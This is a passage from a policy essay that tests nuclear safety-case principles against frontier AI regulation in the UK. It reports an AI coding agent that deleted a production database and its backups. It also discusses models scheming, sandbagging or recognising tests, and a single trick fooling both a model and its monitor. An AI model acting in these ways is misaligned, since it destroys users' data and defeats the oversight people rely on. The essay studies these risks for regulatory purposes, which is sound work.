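AISI is the obvious candidate in Britain, but it lacks a regulator's powers. According to Narayan's answer, its role is to build up evidence about risks and inform the government's decisions. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) praises AISI's expertise but describes the limits of voluntary cooperation. A company may decline to show AISI a new model before release, keep an incident to itself, or go ahead when its own safety assessment is more favourable than the public one.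 The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and the table compares five of its findings with what ONR has.

| What a reviewer needs | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI in the UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A duty on the company to make a case | Licence condition 23 | No legislative framework for frontier AI safety |
| Access | Inspectors can visit the plant | Voluntary cooperation |
| A level of risk to judge against | Basic safety levels | No definition of acceptable harm or risk |
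| Evidence before the dangerous step | Hold points on large projects | No proof of safety before release |
| Power to stop | ONR can restrict or shut down a plant | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights says the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. It also says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy AI, even though those businesses are often in a worse position to spot risks. A nuclear licensee cannot pass on its responsibility in this way. The committee recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would give frontier AI something like the dutyholder it now lacks.

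The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation, called in July for a new regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). ONR has similar powers. AISI could supply the technical skill, either within the regulator or as its adviser. But if AISI itself became the regulator, companies that now share information voluntarily might become more guarded.

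Without such a regulator, outside checks depend largely on the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. That overlooks public bodies such as AISI, but the point about selection matters because a company can choose an assessor it expects to be lenient. Private assessors also have no legal power to stop a release, so their influence depends on what they can publish and whether the company listens. A regulator could still treat their findings as evidence and ask them to repeat a developer's tests.

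Even an AI regulator with all of ONR's powers would control less of its industry than ONR does. Every plant that ONR licenses is in Britain, whereas the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that mostly American and Chinese firms develop the most advanced models, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could require an approved safety case before a company offers a model to British customers, but it would find it much harder to stop a laboratory in California from training the model or using it internally. ONR can order a reactor to shut down years after it started, but a regulator would have to stop an open-weight model before its release, because anyone can download and run it once the weights are public, and no regulator can recall every copy.

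## Applying the nuclear principles to an AI safety case

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and argues that it cannot give anyone serious help with cyber-attacks. This is an inability argument, so it does not depend on safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written jointly by GovAI and AISI staff, sets out how the argument could run.

The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer first lists "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses capture-the-flag exercises to stand in for the real attack. In these exercises, a player breaks into a prepared computer system to find a hidden string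 of text. The claim holds if the model does not raise this person's score to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. Finally, the developer shows that its testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument because it was the simplest and the one developers mostly relied on in 2024. It no longer works well for leading models, which are now much better at hacking. It still suits weaker models, provided the tests can show how weak they are.

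### Ownership and scope

ONR expects the people directly responsible for safety to own the safety case. A reviewer of an AI safety case could ask which manager owns the cyber case and whether that person can withdraw the model if the argument fails, and the developer could answer both questions without new scientific research.

It is less clear that developers use their safety cases in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. This is also an inability argument based on tests. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or written it only as research.

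The reviewers had similar trouble with the scope of the case. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They didn't know whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

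For the cyber case, a reviewer would ask who can use the model, with which tools, and what counts as serious help. The developer should be able to answer from its own plans. If it can't, the reviewer can send the case back before looking at any test results. Barrett and colleagues think early rejection would also have been an option for them if they had been working closely with the company.

### Completeness of the hazard list

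A nuclear dutyholder has to list every fault that could start a serious accident. Goemans and colleagues ask less of AI developers, who should look thoroughly for risk models but need to test only the "easiest" ones, which require the least skill. They reason that if the AI model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The shortcut works only if all attacks depend on the same skills. A model might be poor at finding software flaws but able to write ten thousand emails that trick people into revealing their passwords. The paper acknowledges that the template measures how much a model improves an attacker's skill, and that it also needs to cover larger numbers of attacks and attacks by AI acting alone. The paper does not try to list unfamiliar kinds of attack, and relies on monitoring after release to catch them.

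Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers draw up their own list of ways the system could cause harm before looking at how it compares with the developer's. Google DeepMind had argued that a scheming AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. In response, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The failure shows that one bad change can pass a company's ordinary checks and do enormous damage, though because it was an accident, it does not prove that a saboteur could have got the same update through.

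A second list can reveal omissions but cannot prove that none remain. Nuclear engineers have the same problem, though decades of operating records help them. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for a general-purpose model.

### Whether the tests measure the danger

A nuclear dutyholder has to check its computer models against experiments. The equivalent question for an AI safety case is whether a low score on capture-the-flag exercises means that the model would be of little use in a real attack.

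A developer can ask experts, or run an experiment in which people of varying skill attempt the exercises with and without the model. Goemans and colleagues prefer experiments but warn that volunteers may lack a real attacker's motives. They add that a company eager to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. A reviewer could therefore have outsiders choose some of the tasks.

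Barrett and colleagues found this step weak in the Google DeepMind case. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks the company had designed, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that it would lack such stealth in use.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little time or too few tools. AISI (2026) and Irregular, an AI security company, found that recent models' success rates on cyber tasks rose with their token budgets, and that evaluators need large budgets to understand what these models can do. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a larger budget lets it work for longer.

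A nuclear inspector would recognise this as a possible cliff edge. The AI reviewer could ask the developer to plot the success rate against the budget. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the developer has not found the limit of the model's ability, and a well-funded attacker may get further. Anyone with enough computing power can run this check. The developer could also leave a wide margin below the danger threshold to allow for ability its tests missed, but leading models no longer have much room for one.

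### How many trials the numbers would take

The GovAI paper by Buhl and colleagues sketches a safety case in which the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people should be below one in ten million a year. ONR uses the same figure as its lower level for accidents that kill 100 or more.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate this low. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers must bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* trials with no failures. That means about 3,000 trials for a failure rate of one in a thousand, and about 30 million for one in ten million.

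Even this figure understates the testing needed, because the threshold applies to a whole year of use, not to a single attempt. If attackers made 1,000 serious attempts a year, each could have at most about a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing the disaster. Testers would then need 30 billion trials.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers deliberately choose requests that are likely to cause failures. A tester might try 3,000 requests and see no failures, while an attacker searches for a wording that works and can then share it with others. A failure rate of one in a million ordinary requests therefore does not limit how often someone who knows a successful wording can cause a failure.

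A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, a hypothetical problem and thought it very unlikely that the models of the time were capable of it. Some models have since remarked during a test that they seem to be in one. In their 2026 review, Barrett and colleagues found no proof that ruled out sandbagging by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked basic "situational awareness", meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Neither finding is evidence that it sandbagged. But 30 million tests may reveal no more than 30 would if a model can tell tests from real use and has some reason to hide its abilities.

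As a partial remedy, testers can train the model further on examples of successful attacks, which should make its skills hard to hide. Goemans and colleagues warn that this can fail if the examples are poor, and that a hostile state may have better ones.

They decided not to set a numerical threshold, because attaching one to test results would suggest a precision nobody can achieve. Buhl worked on both papers, so the one-in-ten-million figure is better read as an example of what a threshold might look like than as something a developer could demonstrate.

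### Independent layers of protection

Nobody has run a reactor for 30 million years either, so nuclear engineers calculate very small probabilities by combining larger ones that they can measure. For example, they test a pump thousands of times, estimate how often it fails to start, and multiply that rate by the chance that the backup fails too.

An AI developer could try the same approach. Suppose its model helps with one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one in 1,000 of those. If the failures are independent, one dangerous request in a million gets through. The developer could support each figure with about 3,000 trials, whereas testing the combination directly would take about 3 million.

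The calculation holds only if the model and the monitor fail independently. If one dangerous request in 10,000 uses a trick that fools both, the combined failure rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated rate. The risk is greatest when the monitor is a similar model. Testing the two separately would not reveal the problem, so a reviewer should ask for tests that attack both together.

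Robert Stroud of Adelard, a safety consultancy, gives an example of lost independence in *Assurance Cases* (2026). The founder of the company PocketOS reported that an AI coding agent had deleted its production database and all the backups on the same storage with a single command. The backups were not an independent second layer of protection because the agent could delete them too.

A pure inability case has no second layer, so if its claim about the model is wrong, nothing else in the argument prevents the harm. ONR would be reluctant to accept such a case for a serious hazard. Someone reviewing an AI safety case could reasonably ask the developer to add safeguards anyway, such as checks on who uses the model and filters on its output, and to justify them separately.

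### The two-legged approach to software

ONR already has a two-legged approach to judging software that engineers cannot test exhaustively. For the first leg, production excellence, the makers show that they followed good practice from the specification to the finished system, and make up for any shortfalls with extra work. For the second, independent confidence-building measures, people outside the production team examine the finished product, for example by analysing the code without running it or by running large numbers of statistically chosen tests. Stroud explains that the same technique cannot count towards both legs.

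ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which the regulator commissioned from Adelard, considers whether this approach works for machine learning. The consultants concluded that the Safety Assessment Principles were strong, but the guidance under them would need interpretation and new rationale.

Their main difficulty was that ONR had not explained what each leg was supposed to establish. They found three possible readings. Each leg might be enough on its own to show that the software is fit for use, the second might concentrate on weak spots in the first, or the first might cover only how well the makers worked while the second covers fitness for use. Engineers can tolerate this vagueness with conventional software because they know from long experience which checks are useful. With machine learning, they have to invent equivalent checks, which is hard when nobody has written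 down what the original checks were for.

Some of the existing requirements are also hard to apply. ONR asks for complete checking of the finished software, but an image classifier can receive more images than anyone could test. Checkers normally compare a program with its specification, but much of a machine-learning system's specification is implicit in its training data. The 2021 consultants found no detailed guidance on managing that data.

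Five years later, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also written for ONR, still describes problems with both legs. Good practice in AI development changes so fast that any written version may soon be out of date. Independent checks of a trained model are often limited to testing it from the outside, and the model can behave erratically on inputs that fall between the tested ones. Adelard concluded that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, but would still allow AI in a plant if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable.

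Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) sets out three phases of research and deployment. The consultants consider AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment, and put the nuclear industry early in phase one, which was supposed to last one to two years. They suggest replacing the two legs with arguments about specific properties of a system, such as its accuracy. They expect general-purpose AI tools to become justifiable only in the last phase, three to ten years away.

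ONR has also tried its approach on two proposed uses of AI, with ten partner organisations over seven months. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers a system that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds and others that help to sort and store radioactive waste. All the systems use narrow machine learning, where engineers train a model on labelled examples for one task and then leave it unchanged. The target for the welds is a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, with 95% confidence. By the formula above, detecting all of about 30 representative defects would be enough to show this. One of the waste systems currently detects about 80% of the items it should, but a separate, non-AI radiation detector checks the items it picks out.

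ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with the existing framework, but stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position.

### What the nuclear work implies for frontier AI

The ONR and Adelard reports are about AI inside nuclear plants. None of them considers whether ONR's principles could be used to judge a frontier model, so their favourable findings do not support that idea.

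The difficulties they describe probably also apply to general-purpose AI, and more severely. If engineers struggle to specify or fully test a system that looks for cracks in welds, they will struggle more with one that answers any question from millions of people. The reasons for optimism apply less well. A nuclear company can put a radiation detector behind its AI, but a developer has no equally simple device for distinguishing code that defends a network from code that attacks it.

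The developer's task is easier in one way, because a cyber inability case only has to show that the model is bad at something, whereas a weld inspector has to be shown to be reliable. A small model that fails every beginner's exercise, even with a large budget and good tools, is probably safe in this respect, and showing this doesn't take 30 million trials. The argument gets harder to make as the model approaches the threshold, and leading models are near it.

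### Change after approval

ONR expects a safety case to stay current as the plant changes. For the cyber case, Goemans and colleagues ask for monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. They say these measures could fail if the harm happens faster than the company can react, or if the company is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product.

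A reviewer could ask for a test of the emergency procedure and for a list of findings that would end the approval. Barrett and colleagues recommend something similar, because an inability case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are actively trying to improve many of them. The list might include a new tool that doubles the model's score, or a real attack in which the model gave substantial help.

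Engineers can often replace a valve in a nuclear plant and show that the rest of the system is unaffected, but Adelard points out that retraining an AI component to correct one error can change its behaviour on every other input. The developer would therefore have to repeat its tests after each update. It could do this for a model on its own servers, although frequent updates would make the testing expensive.

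### Is it too early?

One could conclude that it is too early to apply the nuclear template to AI. A reviewer of an AI safety case has little of the settled good practice that an ONR inspector starts from, and no credible calculation to use instead. That leaves the reviewer with personal judgement, which a company with more staff and expertise can easily dispute. ONR itself is starting with narrow AI systems that have other protection around them.

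The opposite view is that general principles are most useful when standards are missing. A regulator that waits for a detailed rulebook on AI will have nothing to apply until it arrives. ONR concluded from its trial that goal-setting regulation copes with new technology better than rules do. It was judging its own system, but the Google DeepMind review offers some support from outside the regulator. The reviewers had no mature AI standard to work from, and still found an undefined harm, an undefined system and evidence that did not extend to the main claim. Bloomfield also worked on ONR's 2021 study, so the two are not entirely independent.

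The second view is more convincing for finding faults in a case, and the first for approving one. A reviewer can see that a developer has left out a hazard without knowing how safe the model must be. But to approve a powerful model, the reviewer needs positive evidence that the danger is small, and nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence for leading models. A regulator using the nuclear principles today would therefore have to refuse many cases or attach strict conditions, such as releasing the model first to a small group of vetted customers. ONR suggests a similar approach for AI in nuclear plants, where operators would start with tight controls and could relax them as they learn how the system fails.
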